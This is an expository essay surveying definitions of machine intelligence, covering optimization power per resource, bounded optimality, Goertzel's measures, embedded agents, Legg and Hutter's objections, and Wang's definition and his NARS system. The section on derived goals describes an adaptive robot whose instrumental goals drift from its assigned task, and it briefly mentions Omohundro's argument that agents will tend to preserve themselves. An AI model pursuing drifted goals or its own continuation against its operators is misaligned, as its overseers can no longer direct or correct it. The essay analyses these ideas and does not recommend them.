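Each additional bit means that half as many possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome in the best half scores at least 1 bit, and one that only a millionth of the possibilities match or exceed scores about 20 bits.

Suppose a courier has 4,096 possible routes and prefers shorter ones. System A finds the fourth-shortest route and uses 5 joules of energy, while system B finds the shortest and uses 24.

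| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Routes at least as good | 4 of 4,096 (1 in 1,024) | 1 of 4,096 |
| Optimization power | 10 bits | 12 bits |
| Energy | 5 joules | 24 joules |
| Bits per joule | 2 | 0.5 |

B is the stronger optimizer, but A is four times as efficient. If we follow Muehlhauser and divide optimization power by resources used, A is more intelligent.

Taken literally, though, dividing results by resources favours methods that achieve little but use very few resources. Picking a route at random yields about 1.4 bits on average, since a random pick is sometimes lucky. If a random pick uses a tenth of a joule, it yields 14 bits per joule, seven times as many as A, yet nobody would call it the most intelligent of the three.

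Another difficulty is that each extra bit is harder to gain than the last, because a blind search has to try about twice as many options. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio of bits to operations is the same, but he suspects that the second mind is better designed. A comparison with blind guessing supports this. Guessing needs about 2⁴⁰ tries, or roughly 1.1 trillion, to reach 40 bits, so if a guess takes one operation, the first mind may be doing no better than guesswork. Reaching 80 bits by guessing would take about a trillion trillion tries.

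One could avoid this by dividing the rarity of the outcome, rather than its logarithm, by the resources. A would then score 1,024/5, or about 205, and B 4,096/24, or about 171. But if B had used only 15 joules, it would score about 273, which beats A on this measure, even though A would still have more bits per joule. The idea of efficiency doesn't determine which of the two divisions to use.

Yudkowsky admits that dividing by total resources is "handwaving". He says he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. To compare A with B, we would have to give A 24 joules and see what it finds. It might do no better than before, since some systems don't improve with more resources. If A did better on 5 joules and B did better on 24, the ordering would leave them unranked. A partial ordering therefore ranks fewer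 pairs of systems than dividing power by resources would, but it is much easier to defend and doesn't reward the random pick.

### Which resources, and which outcomes

The resource in the example was energy, but it could have been time, memory, computing steps, training data or the number of attempts. The choice depends partly on what we are judging. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* treats a system as an algorithm together with its hardware, so the same algorithm is less efficient on a machine that needs more power. Someone comparing only the algorithms would count computing steps instead.

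Yudkowsky counts resources mainly because of natural selection, which has produced butterflies and other things that no engineer can build. He doesn't want a definition of intelligence to rate natural selection as highly as people, because it took 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10⁴⁴ experiments. He thinks human engineers given the same time and number of experiments would produce far better designs.

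A reader of his essay proposed a general test, that something is a resource if an agent could use it for several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. The test is sensible, but it means that agents with different goals may have different lists of resources.

Even with an agreed list of resources, we cannot add joules to bytes without prices. Hanson had suggested borrowing from production theory, in which economists study how output changes with each input and can take relative values from market prices. Yudkowsky objects that this leaves the valuation to hedge funds, and that somebody still has to do it intelligently. Market prices also don't help us measure the intelligence of the whole economy, because a more capable system might value the same inputs quite differently. And many products of thought have no natural unit. If someone writes an essay by drawing on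 a thousand memories, it is hard to say how much of a resource they used.

The choice of which outcomes count as possible can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the courier says that any competent system finds one of the four shortest routes, and counts only those four as possible outcomes. A, which found the fourth shortest, now has 0 bits, while B has 2. B is now the more efficient system, although both found the same routes for the same energy as before.

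People make this kind of adjustment without noticing. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason some people say AI has made no progress. They give no credit for solutions that seem obvious to a human, no matter how hard a chimpanzee would find them. When outcomes vary continuously, they can't be counted, so someone has to decide how much weight each region of possibilities gets.

Another reader criticized the measure using two tasks, each requiring an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though composing music is hard and a few lines of code can do the first task.

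Yudkowsky replies that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the short program immediately. The first task would be the harder of the two for a system that could only guess at random and learn whether each guess was right. He would account for the difference by asking how hard it is to find an algorithm that solves the task. This is a fair reply, but it means that optimization power alone does not measure how much intelligence a task requires. He also accepts that nobody can calculate optimization power exactly for most real problems, and regards it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

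### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, found a way to include resources without dividing by them. His concept of bounded optimality, from 1995, takes the machine as fixed and asks for the best program that it can run. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, write it as follows:

π* = the policy π in Π(M) with the highest value of Σ p(q) · u(h(π, q)), summed over every q in Q

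M is the machine, and Π(M) is the set of policies it can run within its limits of time and memory. Q is a set of environments, and p(q) is the probability of each one. The history h(π, q) is what happens when policy π runs in environment q, and u is a utility function for the task. At each step, the policy runs for a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second. If it hasn't chosen an action by then, the machine takes a default action.

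Suppose three programs can play a fast game in which a late answer is useless. The table gives their average utility on three machines. If a program doesn't finish its calculation in time, it plays the default move and gets a utility of 0.1.

| Program | Steps needed per move | Machine with 1,000 steps | Machine with 1 million | Machine with 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
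| Short search | 900,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Full search | 1 billion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If these are the only programs available, the rule of thumb is best for the slow machine, the short search for the middle one and the full search for the fast one. Time matters only because a program that overruns gets a worse result, so nobody has to choose a penalty for each computing step. A random program that uses little computation gets no credit for doing so.

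However, bounded optimality compares only programs that run on the same machine. A pocket calculator may run the best possible program for its hardware and so count as optimal. Engineers can therefore use the definition as a clear target, but not to judge whether one complete system is more intelligent than another.

### Goertzel's two measures

Ben Goertzel, whose informal definition mentions complex goals in complex environments, proposed two formal measures in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). The first, pragmatic general intelligence, adapts Legg and Hutter's sum. Legg and Hutter treat the goal as part of the environment, while Goertzel gives environments and goals separate weights. People and practical AI systems combine some generality with a good deal of specialisation, so these weights can reflect the situations and goals that matter to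 a particular kind of system.

The second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, also divides by the computational resources used. With simplified letters, and without the time-scale that Goertzel attaches to each goal, it is

Π(π) = Σ p(μ) · p(g | μ) · V(π, μ, g) · p(Q)/Q, summed over all μ, g and Q.

Here p(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and p(g | μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. V is how well the agent π achieves the goal there, and p(Q) is the probability that it uses an amount Q of resources to do so.

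Because the formula averages 1/Q and not Q itself, occasional runs that use little computation raise the score a lot. Suppose one agent uses 10 units of computation half the time and 1,000 units the other half. Its average of 1/Q is about 0.05. An equally successful agent that always uses 100 units gets 0.01, so it scores about a fifth as much, even though it uses about a fifth as much computation on average. A user who pays for the electricity would prefer the second agent. Like all such ratios, the formula can also give a high score to a system that achieves very little if it uses almost no resources.

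Separate weights allow Goertzel to avoid universal intelligence's bias towards goals with short descriptions. In return, someone has to supply both sets of weights.

### An agent that its environment computes

In all of these definitions, the agent runs on a computer outside its environment. Nothing in the environment can damage that computer or change its program, so Orseau and Ring call such agents immortal. A real agent that doesn't recognize that something could alter its memory may take serious risks. Orseau and Ring therefore propose a definition in which the agent is part of its environment.

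They do this in two stages. In the first, which they call space embedding, the environment contains the agent's code and memory. At each step the agent proposes the program it will run next, but the environment determines which program it actually runs. Orseau and Ring point out that no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives a reward of 0 when it contains that agent's code and 1 when it contains any other agent's.

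In the second stage, space-time embedding, the environment also carries out the agent's computations. Actions and observations drop out of the mathematics, and what remains is a sequence of states of the agent. If h is the sequence so far and s is a possible next state, the value is

V(h) = Σ ρ(s | h) · [w · u(hs) + V(hs)], summed over every s.

The environment ρ gives the probability of each next state, u is the utility of the sequence including that state, and w is the weight of that moment, with all the weights adding up to 1. Only the initial program is left to choose, and it can have only a limited number of bits. The most intelligent agent is the initial program with the highest value.

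They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules depending on their neighbours. The agent starts as a square block of cells. Its utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", remains intact, and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders can enter the block and destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it may need to learn about its surroundings to avoid the gliders.

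Under this definition, the environment determines which resources count. It sets how much computation the agent gets, and slowness or waste matters only if the environment makes it harm the agent. In the grid, a program that takes too long to work out an escape loses its heart. But the definition requires a model of the universe, and Orseau and Ring admit that we lack a good one. It is also unclear which cells belong to the agent after the first few steps, because the initial block may move or merge with its surroundings. A theory that aims to measure agents should define their boundaries.

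### Are resource limits superfluous or wrong?

Legg and Hutter reject the whole approach because they consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, they apply to every agent and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, because someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

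Legg and Hutter add that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency is a key goal of AI research, but treat it as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation.

The claim that limits are superfluous does not fit their own formula. Its environments pause until the agent acts, so an agent that takes a second to choose an action gets the same score as one that takes a century to choose the same action. Orseau and Ring note that an actual agent designed according to this measure would compute forever without taking a single action. Leaving out the limits changes which designs score highest, so they cannot be superfluous.

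The formula does take the number of attempts into account, however. An agent that learns from a few rounds, which Legg and Hutter call "data efficient", collects more reward than one that needs thousands. Natural selection needs an enormous number of experiments, so it would presumably do badly on their measure as well. Yudkowsky's favourite example is therefore no reason to prefer his definition to theirs. The two definitions differ only in how they treat the computation between one action and the next.

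Whether limits are wrong depends on how a definition uses them. Legg and Hutter's objection is strongest when the limit is fixed. They discuss a test by W. D. Smith that includes only problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A machine that could sometimes solve harder problems would surely be more intelligent, but Smith's test would not measure the difference.

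The rat is a good objection to defining intelligence as a ratio of results to resources, because dividing by brain mass would make the rat hundreds of times as intelligent as a person. A defender could accept this result on the grounds that the rat's brain would be remarkably well engineered, but most people distinguish how well a brain is designed from how clever the animal is.

Kurzweil's and Omohundro's definitions are less vulnerable to this objection because they mention limited resources but don't divide results by them. The rat and the human both solve their problems with limited resources, so they can count as equally intelligent. The definitions would also still apply to a more powerful kind of computer, since its resources would be larger but still limited. The objection therefore defeats dividing results by resources, but a definition can still require that a system get its results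 with a realistic amount of resources.

### Block's look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test without reasoning, by looking up every reply in a table. The table would be finite but enormous. Legg and Hutter report that people can predict English text well enough to compress it to about one bit per character. At that rate, there are roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, likely inputs of 1,000 characters from a judge, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

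Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" whether an agent relies on such a table. They must therefore accept that a device that only looks up answers can be as intelligent as a person, and give it full credit for answers that somebody else must have worked out. Nobody can build such a table, so they will never have to make that judgement about a real machine.

Those who count resources can call the table unintelligent because it is so wasteful, but that depends on which resources they count. Finding one entry among 10³⁰¹ in a sorted table takes about 1,000 comparisons. If only the work done for each answer counts, the table is far more efficient than a human brain and therefore more intelligent than a human. To avoid this conclusion, they have to count either the storage or the work of filling in the table. If they count the work of filling it in, they should also count training against an AI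 system, and perhaps the evolution of the human brain against people.

Anyone who defines intelligence this way also has to accept that two systems can behave identically in every situation and still differ in intelligence. No test of outward behaviour is then enough, so an examiner has to inspect how the system works internally. Some researchers welcome this. R. R. Gudwin wanted to judge intelligent systems partly by their architecture, and David Dowe proposed adding to the Turing test a requirement that the machine hold a compressed representation of its subject, which a lookup table lacks.

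Legg and Hutter's position is good enough for a buyer who only wants to know what a machine can do. It is much less useful as a guide to building one, because a bigger lookup table can always satisfy a definition that ignores resources. Resource limits are worth including by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness. For example, Goertzel argues in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) that a system with human-like goals and feasible resources needs several specialised kinds of memory that can help each other. There would be no reason to expect this if resources were unlimited.

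### Any preference, but one that someone has to supply

The efficiency definitions allow a very wide range of goals. An entry by plex (2022) on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes optimization of the world "according to the agent's preferences" and does not restrict what those preferences are. But optimization power cannot be calculated until someone has specified a preference ordering. If the courier preferred long routes, A's result would be among the worst and would score about 0.001 bits instead of 10.

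The ordering must also be consistent. If a system prefers outcome A to B, B to C and C to A, there is no set of "at least as good" outcomes to count, and Yudkowsky says we cannot interpret such a system as optimizing.

An observer often has to infer a system's preferences from its behaviour, but Hanson pointed out that almost any behaviour is optimal for some preference. If a coin is tossed 30 times, one can credit it with 30 bits of optimization power by supposing that it wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answered that a supposed preference counts only if it shortens the description of events. Stating that the coin wanted this sequence takes 30 bits, so it does not shorten the description. Saying that a chess program wants to win takes few words and helps predict the results of many games. This test works for systems with stable and fairly simple aims. A system with complicated or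 changing aims may look weaker than it is, because the observer has inferred the wrong preferences.

In bounded optimality and in Orseau and Ring's definition, whoever defines the task chooses the utility function, and the agent need not represent it. Goertzel allows many goals, each with its own weight. None of these definitions makes survival a final goal, though Omohundro argues elsewhere that agents with other goals will usually have a reason to preserve themselves. The agent with the heart survives because Orseau and Ring chose a utility function that rewards survival. They also mention one that counts the live cells in the whole grid. An initial program could score very well on that function by starting a process of growth that destroys the program itself.

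## Intelligence as adaptation with too little knowledge and time

The efficiency definitions weigh a system's results against the resources it uses. Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks scarcity makes intelligence necessary. He defines intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, a system that already knows a correct procedure and has time to run it may be very useful, but it isn't using intelligence, however little energy it needs.

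Suppose the courier with 4,096 routes has a program that can check every route before the van leaves. It finds the shortest one each morning, which counts as 12 bits of optimization power, and on a fast enough computer it does so with very few resources. By Wang's definition, this is ordinary computation. Intelligence becomes relevant if new orders arrive while the program is running, if roads close without notice, or if a customer asks the courier to leave a parcel somewhere dry and the program has no procedure for that.

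### What counts as too little

Wang begins with the textbook meaning of computation. Someone solves a problem by defining it as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finding an algorithm that carries out the mapping, and implementing the algorithm on a machine. Sorting a list works this way. The method fails if nobody can state the problem as a mapping, or if the system has no algorithm for it or lacks the time or memory to run one. People face such problems all the time and still live reasonably well. Wang proposes to call the ability to do so intelligence.

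He calls knowledge sufficient when the system knows how to solve the problem perfectly, and resources sufficient when they allow it to carry out the procedure. He assumes that an intelligent system normally has too little of both, which he calls the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR). The assumption has three parts.

The system is *finite*, meaning its speed and memory stay roughly constant over any given period. This is true of every real machine but not of many theoretical models, including AIXI. Because its resources are limited, a finite system has to decide what to work on and what to drop.

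The system works in *real time*. New tasks can arrive at any moment, even while it is busy, and every task has a time limit, either a fixed deadline or a general pressure to be quick. A solution loses value as time passes, so a correct answer can be worthless if it comes late. Agents in Legg and Hutter's formula never face this problem, because their environments don't advance until they act.

The system is also *open* to tasks of any content. It may read only one language or receive only certain signals, but within those limits people can tell it or ask it anything, including things that contradict its beliefs or exceed its skills. A chess program is not open in this sense because it accepts only chess positions.

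This definition differs from others based on limited resources mainly in its openness, because under AIKR a system may not turn away unfamiliar tasks. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for decision-making by people who can't consider everything. Wang points out that limited resources may still be enough for some problems, so a system could satisfy Simon's idea by accepting only tasks it can already handle. A pocket calculator does this, and it can also count as optimal under Russell's bounded optimality. Russell's theory also selects the best program from a given set, whereas Wang wants the system to assemble a new procedure from smaller parts, under time pressure it can't predict.

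Wang argues that a system can complete a task satisfactorily even though its knowledge and resources were insufficient, because the shortage exists when the system starts on the task and AIKR describes its overall situation. An intelligent system will also have many easy tasks for which it knows enough. This seems right, but it means that nobody can tell from a single answer whether producing it took intelligence. A child who works out 17 × 6 for the first time gives the same answer as one who remembers it from yesterday.

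### What counts as adapting

Wang reserves "intelligence" for adaptation within the lifetime of a single system, where the changes depend on that system's own experience. Species adapt through natural selection, but the variations arise without regard to experience, and later events determine which of them last. Wang can therefore exclude natural selection without counting resources, as Yudkowsky had to do to avoid rating it too highly.

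For Wang, a system adapts if it adjusts its behaviour according to its experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Legg and Hutter judge the player with the ten-dollar notes in a similar way, but they appeal to an average over all computable environments, which Wang does not use. He argues that a system can assume the future will resemble the past, but that nothing guarantees it, not even a probability distribution over possible futures.

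Intelligence is an advantage only in an environment that changes slowly enough for experience to remain useful. In an environment that hardly changes, a system with fixed responses is usually simpler and more efficient, and in one that changes unpredictably, nothing works. Wang says that the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes, which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers.

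If intelligence is judged by the attempt to adapt rather than by success, a system that changes its behaviour at random after every setback could qualify, because it too is responding to experience. Few people would call it intelligent. Wang therefore needs a standard for using experience well, which he calls relative rationality: doing the best that the available knowledge and resources allow. This brings success back into the definition, as success in using evidence. How demanding the standard is depends on the rules for handling evidence, which the definition does not supply.

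### Five ways for a computer to resemble a person

Wang arrives at his definition by asking in what respect an intelligent computer should be like a human mind. He describes each of them by a sequence of percepts P, a sequence of internal states S and a sequence of actions A. Capital letters stand for whole sequences, and small letters for single items in them. With C for the computer, H for the human and ≈ for "is similar to", he distinguishes five types of definition:

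| Type | What has to be similar | Typical project |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | P(C) ≈ P(H), S(C) ≈ S(H), A(C) ≈ A(H) | Simulating the brain |
| Behaviour | P(C) ≈ P(H), A(C) ≈ A(H) | Passing the Turing test |
| Capability | p(C) ≈ p(H), a(C) ≈ a(H) at some moment in each sequence | Solving a problem that people solve |
| Function | f(C) ≈ f(H), where a = f(p) | Building a planner or a learning algorithm |
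| Principle | F(C) ≈ F(H), where A = F(P) | AIXI, or Wang's own system |

The definitions by structure and behaviour tie intelligence closely to human beings. Wang compares the structural definition to insisting that an aircraft fly like a bird, which would rule out many good designs. The behavioural definition would exclude an intelligent extraterrestrial, who could hardly pass for a person in conversation. He notes that Turing meant his test only as a sufficient condition and acknowledged that a machine might think very differently from a human.

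Definitions by capability require only that a computer produce solutions similar to a human's on similar problems. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, for instance, suggested measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Wang asks why these problems need intelligence when others do not. If the answer is that only a human mind can solve them, a problem stops needing intelligence once a machine solves it, which is the source of the old joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

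Under a definition by function, a computer is intelligent if it gets from problems to answers in a similar way to a person, even if the problems and answers themselves are different. AI textbooks follow this approach, with separate chapters on search, learning, planning and other functions. But researchers who specify each function in isolation tend to make incompatible assumptions, which Wang says makes the functions hard to combine.

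A definition by principle relates a system's whole experience to its whole behaviour. Two systems can follow the same principle F and behave quite differently because their experiences differ. Wang can therefore take the human mind as his main example without expecting a machine to act like a person, since a robot with different sensors and a different history should act differently.

Wang considers these five views of human intelligence rather than five parts of it, and success in one need not bring success in another. Even a perfect copy of a brain would not behave like a person without a human body and human experience. The type of definition also affects what "superintelligence" can mean. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can go far beyond people. If it is a principle that people understand well enough to build into a machine, Wang thinks machines may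 solve more problems than people can but will remain comprehensible. The inference that they will remain comprehensible is doubtful, because someone can know every rule of arithmetic and still be unable to follow a calculation with a billion steps.

### How NARS handles evidence and time

Wang has built his definition into a program called NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. "Non-axiomatic" means that the system can revise any of its beliefs about the world. Its designers supply the grammar, the inference rules and the routines that control memory. Its beliefs, goals and skills come mostly from experience, and they can all change.

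A NARS belief carries a truth value, which measures how far past experience supports it. In the standard version of the logic, this consists of two numbers. If w is the amount of relevant evidence and w⁺ is the part of it that supports the belief, then

frequency f = w⁺ / w

confidence c = w / (w + k)

Here k is a positive constant, usually 1. Suppose a delivery robot running NARS has crossed a bridge on four mornings and found it clear on three. Its belief that the bridge is clear in the morning has a frequency of 3/4 = 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5 = 0.8. Then it receives a traffic log showing that the bridge was clear on five of 16 other mornings. The two sets of evidence don't overlap, so NARS adds them, giving 8 clear mornings out of 20.

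| Evidence | Frequency | Confidence | Possible frequency after one more morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 clear morning of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 to 0.43 |

Confidence therefore indicates how stable the frequency is. When k is 1, the width of the range in the last column is 1 − c. After a single clear morning, the frequency is as high as it can be, but one bad morning would cut it in half. After 20 mornings, another observation would barely change it. Confidence never reaches 1, because new evidence can always arrive.

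Wang contrasts this with probability theory, where a single number expresses the probability of an event, though a Bayesian statistician can also keep both counts and calculate how much the next observation would change the estimate. His stronger reason for departing from probability theory is that a finite system cannot keep all its beliefs consistent. NARS may hold two conflicting beliefs for a long time before it happens to process them together.

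This is because NARS always has more to do than it can finish. It gives each task a priority based on experience and divides its processing time in proportion. In a simplified version with three tasks whose priorities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, about 600 of the next 1,000 inference steps would go to the first, 300 to the second and 100 to the third. Priorities change as the system works and as new tasks arrive, so the system may drop a task before drawing every possible conclusion from it.

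If someone asks the robot whether the bridge will be clear and wants an immediate answer, it may find only the belief based on its own four mornings and answer that the bridge is probably clear. With more time, it may also find the traffic log, combine the two beliefs and change its answer. Either answer is reasonable given what the robot had considered by then. If someone asks again next week, the robot may reason differently and reach a different conclusion, because its memory and other tasks will have changed.

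Wang says that attention, forgetting and the association of ideas all arise from this way of sharing time, without anyone programming them separately. NARS also reproduces several well-known human biases. Psychologists usually class these as errors because they compare people with classical logic or probability theory, which ignore limits on knowledge and time. Wang regards them as unavoidable results of adapting under such limits.

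By Carnap's standard of fruitfulness, this is good evidence for the definition. An engineer following it would build a reasoner that can be interrupted and whose beliefs can all be revised. The definition also helps the engineer decide when not to use such a reasoner, since Wang advises against using NARS for any application where the designer already has an efficient program. But a system designed from a definition may still not be very capable. Wang concedes that most people will doubt definitions by principle until a system built on one is widely recognised as intelligent.

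### Derived goals and how they drift

NARS receives tasks from outside and derives others by reasoning. Suppose the company tells the delivery robot to bring parcels on time. The robot believes that the bridge is usually blocked and that blocked bridges cause delays, so it derives the goal of avoiding the bridge, and from that the goal of learning the side streets. The robot has these instrumental goals only because they seem to help with the original task.

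Derived goals can lose their connection to the original task. If the city widens the bridge and traffic begins to flow, crossing it would again serve the original task, but a robot that avoids the bridge gets no new evidence and keeps its old belief. Similarly, AIXI under a dogmatic prior never discovers that hell does not exist. A derived goal also has its own priority and place in memory, so the robot may go on exploring side streets after the company has stopped asking for deliveries, or spend so much time on them that parcels arrive late.

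A finite system lacks the resources to check every action against the task it started from, and the beliefs it would use for checking may be out of date. Drift from that task therefore follows from the conditions in Wang's definition, and better engineering can reduce it but not rule it out. The psychologist Gordon Allport described the same thing in people and called it functional autonomy. For example, someone who went to sea for the wages may still long for the sea after retiring.

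People set the system's first goals, and the system adds to them. It has many goals at once, which may conflict and which change with experience. Wang concludes that regulators should treat such a system differently from one whose behaviour is fixed before it is switched on, because an adaptive system will get even its moral knowledge mainly from experience.

Wang's definition does not require a system to survive. He mentions that people survive without perfect solutions, but only to explain the ability he means. He judges adaptation by the attempt, so a system that uses its experience sensibly is intelligent even if something it couldn't have foreseen then destroys it. He also says that NARS can acquire skills only if its surroundings are not too chaotic or adversarial to adapt to.

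### Whether success should count for more

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published Wang's article in August 2019 and a set of commentaries on it in 2020. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, challenge the definition itself most directly. They agree that coping with scarcity is an important sign of intelligence, but describe two kinds of intelligent system that they think the definition may leave out.

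A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely faces a shortage. Crosby and Shevlin's example is bees, which navigate by landmarks, the sun's position, polarised light on overcast days, and tracking their own speed and direction. When one method fails, they use another. Bees specialise in navigation, but Crosby and Shevlin think one can imagine a system equally well equipped in every domain, and that it would still be intelligent.

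Crosby and Shevlin's "Fragile Genius" is a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't manage to get food, clothes or even manuscript paper. He or she depends entirely on other people and copes badly with unfamiliar situations. Crosby and Shevlin add that most people today are in a similar position, since few of us could feed ourselves or treat an injury without the knowledge and technology society provides. They conclude that a definition should give more weight to how complex a system's tasks are and how well it performs them.

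The composer is the weaker counterexample. Composing meets the conditions Wang describes, because nobody has an algorithm for writing a dazzling symphony and a composer doesn't have time to consider every combination of notes. A composer who is helpless in the kitchen adapts better in one domain than in another, which the definition allows because it treats intelligence as a matter of degree.

The expert is a problem for Wang's definition. He could reply that a system open to every possible task will never have enough knowledge for all of them, so a complete expert can't exist. But a nearly complete one could, and by his definition, the more it knew, the less occasion it would have to use intelligence. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, reports a remark by his colleague Daniel Schlegel that without the word "capacity" in the definition, an action would stop being intelligent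 once the system understood it well enough not to need to adapt. With the word included, an expert who can still learn remains intelligent while working from routine, but one who has lost the ability to learn does not. The two sides' disagreement about that second expert is over how to use the word "intelligent".

Crosby and Shevlin also defend deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward. Wang had written that such methods struggle to learn continuously from data that arrives piece by piece. Crosby and Shevlin reply that researchers in the field also want lifelong, open-ended learning with many objectives, and have begun testing systems in finite, open and real-time settings. In 2020 they described this research as in its infancy.

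### Whether the definition is too narrow

Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts Wang's definition as one among several but objects to making it the definition of the field. He favours a "big tent" in which researchers with different aims work side by side, some of them without any definition. He prefers the wording of a 2016 report he co-wrote, which describes AI as a science and a set of technologies that are inspired by the ways people sense, learn, reason and act, but that typically work quite differently.

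Wang and Stone disagree less than they seem to. Wang also says that there is no single correct working definition, and he doesn't expect a consensus soon. Stone wants to decide who belongs to the field, so a broad description suits him, while Wang wants to decide what to build. They do disagree about whether the current mixture does harm. Wang thinks that researchers are confusing several different subjects, and Stone thinks that the field benefits from the variety. Stone also denies that policymakers need a general definition of AI, because he would rather have separate rules for each sector.

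Stone also argues that the definition does not stand alone, because a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "adapt" and "insufficient" mean. This criticism bears on Carnap's requirement of exactness and is fair, but Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition needs at least as much explanation before anyone can use it. The more serious problem is that Wang's explanation leads to a list of conditions and a design, whereas Legg and Hutter's leads to a formula that gives every agent a score.

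### Whether adaptation is a kind of computation

Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, disputes the contrast between intelligence and computation because, on his view, doing one's best with limited means is already a kind of computation. AI researchers have always used heuristics, and he defines a heuristic for one problem as an algorithm that fully solves another problem, whose solution is good enough for the first. For example, a route planner can repeatedly find the nearest remaining address. It solves that problem correctly, and the resulting route is often an acceptable answer to the harder problem of finding the shortest tour.

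Wang accepts that NARS runs on algorithms, like any other program, and that each inference step follows one. He claims that the path from a problem to its solution doesn't, because the system puts the steps together as it goes and may never repeat the sequence. But his own formula for definitions by principle, A = F(P), makes the whole sequence of actions a function of the whole sequence of percepts. If NARS starts in a fixed state and uses no random numbers, another computer given the same percepts at the same times would produce the same actions. NARS can therefore answer the same question differently at different times, but under these conditions its full history of percepts determines its actions. Wang's distinction between single steps and whole solutions is useful for designers, though it doesn't put intelligence outside computation.

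Rapaport also complains that Wang has defined only intelligence and not AI. He would replace "artificial intelligence" with "computational cognition", the study of how much of cognition is computable, where cognition includes perception, memory, language, emotion and much else. He considers the worry that such a list breaks the subject into fragments. He answers that separate modules could work together under a central coordinator, and that fragmentation hasn't seriously held back mathematics or physics. His definition describes a research field well, but it doesn't provide a way to judge whether one system is more intelligent than another.

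### Adding discretion

Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls Wang's definition the most important one proposed so far. In his view, its main merit is the idea that a system short of knowledge and resources has to create new programs. The physical world is too varied for anyone to work out every response beforehand, so an agent has to find out what knowledge it lacks and produce it. He thinks this explains why people stop calling a program intelligent once it becomes familiar. If engineers designed it in the usual way and it can't create new programs, it was ordinary software from the start.

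Thórisson criticizes the word "adaptation" because people also use it for sand taking the shape of a bucket. He proposes the phrase "discretionarily constrained adaptation", meaning that the agent or someone else can freely add constraints on how it adapts. For example, one can ask a person to do the dishes without breaking them, or to do them before noon, but nobody can give such instructions to natural selection. People also set constraints for themselves, as when a teacher decides to grade assignments before noon to leave the afternoon free for writing.

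Wang had already excluded evolution by restricting intelligence to a single lifetime, so the addition isn't needed for that, but it does change the goal structure. Thórisson holds that the ability to define, compare and change goals is a hallmark of general intelligence, and that more flexible goals make a system better at solving problems. In NARS, goals change as a result of scarcity, and some of these changes are unintended drift. The amended definition makes the ability to take on new constraints deliberately part of intelligence. A system that adapted very well in pursuit of a single goal it could not change could still qualify if it accepted new constraints on how to pursue that goal, though it would rank lower on flexibility of goals.

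### Skill and the rate at which it grows

If intelligence is the capacity to adapt, a score on a set of problems doesn't measure it directly. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) uses S(t) for a system's ability to solve problems at time t, which he calls skill, and S′(t) for the rate at which that ability changes, which he calls intelligence. For a conventional program, S is constant, so S′ is zero. In ordinary machine learning, S rises during training and then levels off, so S′ falls towards zero. For a system that keeps adapting, he treats S′ as roughly constant.

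Suppose two programs take the same test every day. One scores 80 out of 100 every time. The other starts at 10 and gains three points a day. After ten days the scores are 80 and 40, and a buyer who needs the work done that afternoon should choose the first program. According to Wang, the second is more intelligent. If it keeps improving at the same rate, it will overtake the first on the 24th day of practice.

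This gives Wang an answer to Crosby and Shevlin, although he doesn't present it as one. He would call the Resilient Expert's high S expertise and say that the intelligence lay in acquiring it. His view also explains why IQ tests work better for people than for machines. Psychologists originally calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplying by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 125. Wang reads this as a measure of learning speed. Because people begin life with fairly similar abilities, those who know more at a given age have generally learned faster. Computers can start with any level of ability, so a high score may reflect only what the programmer put in.

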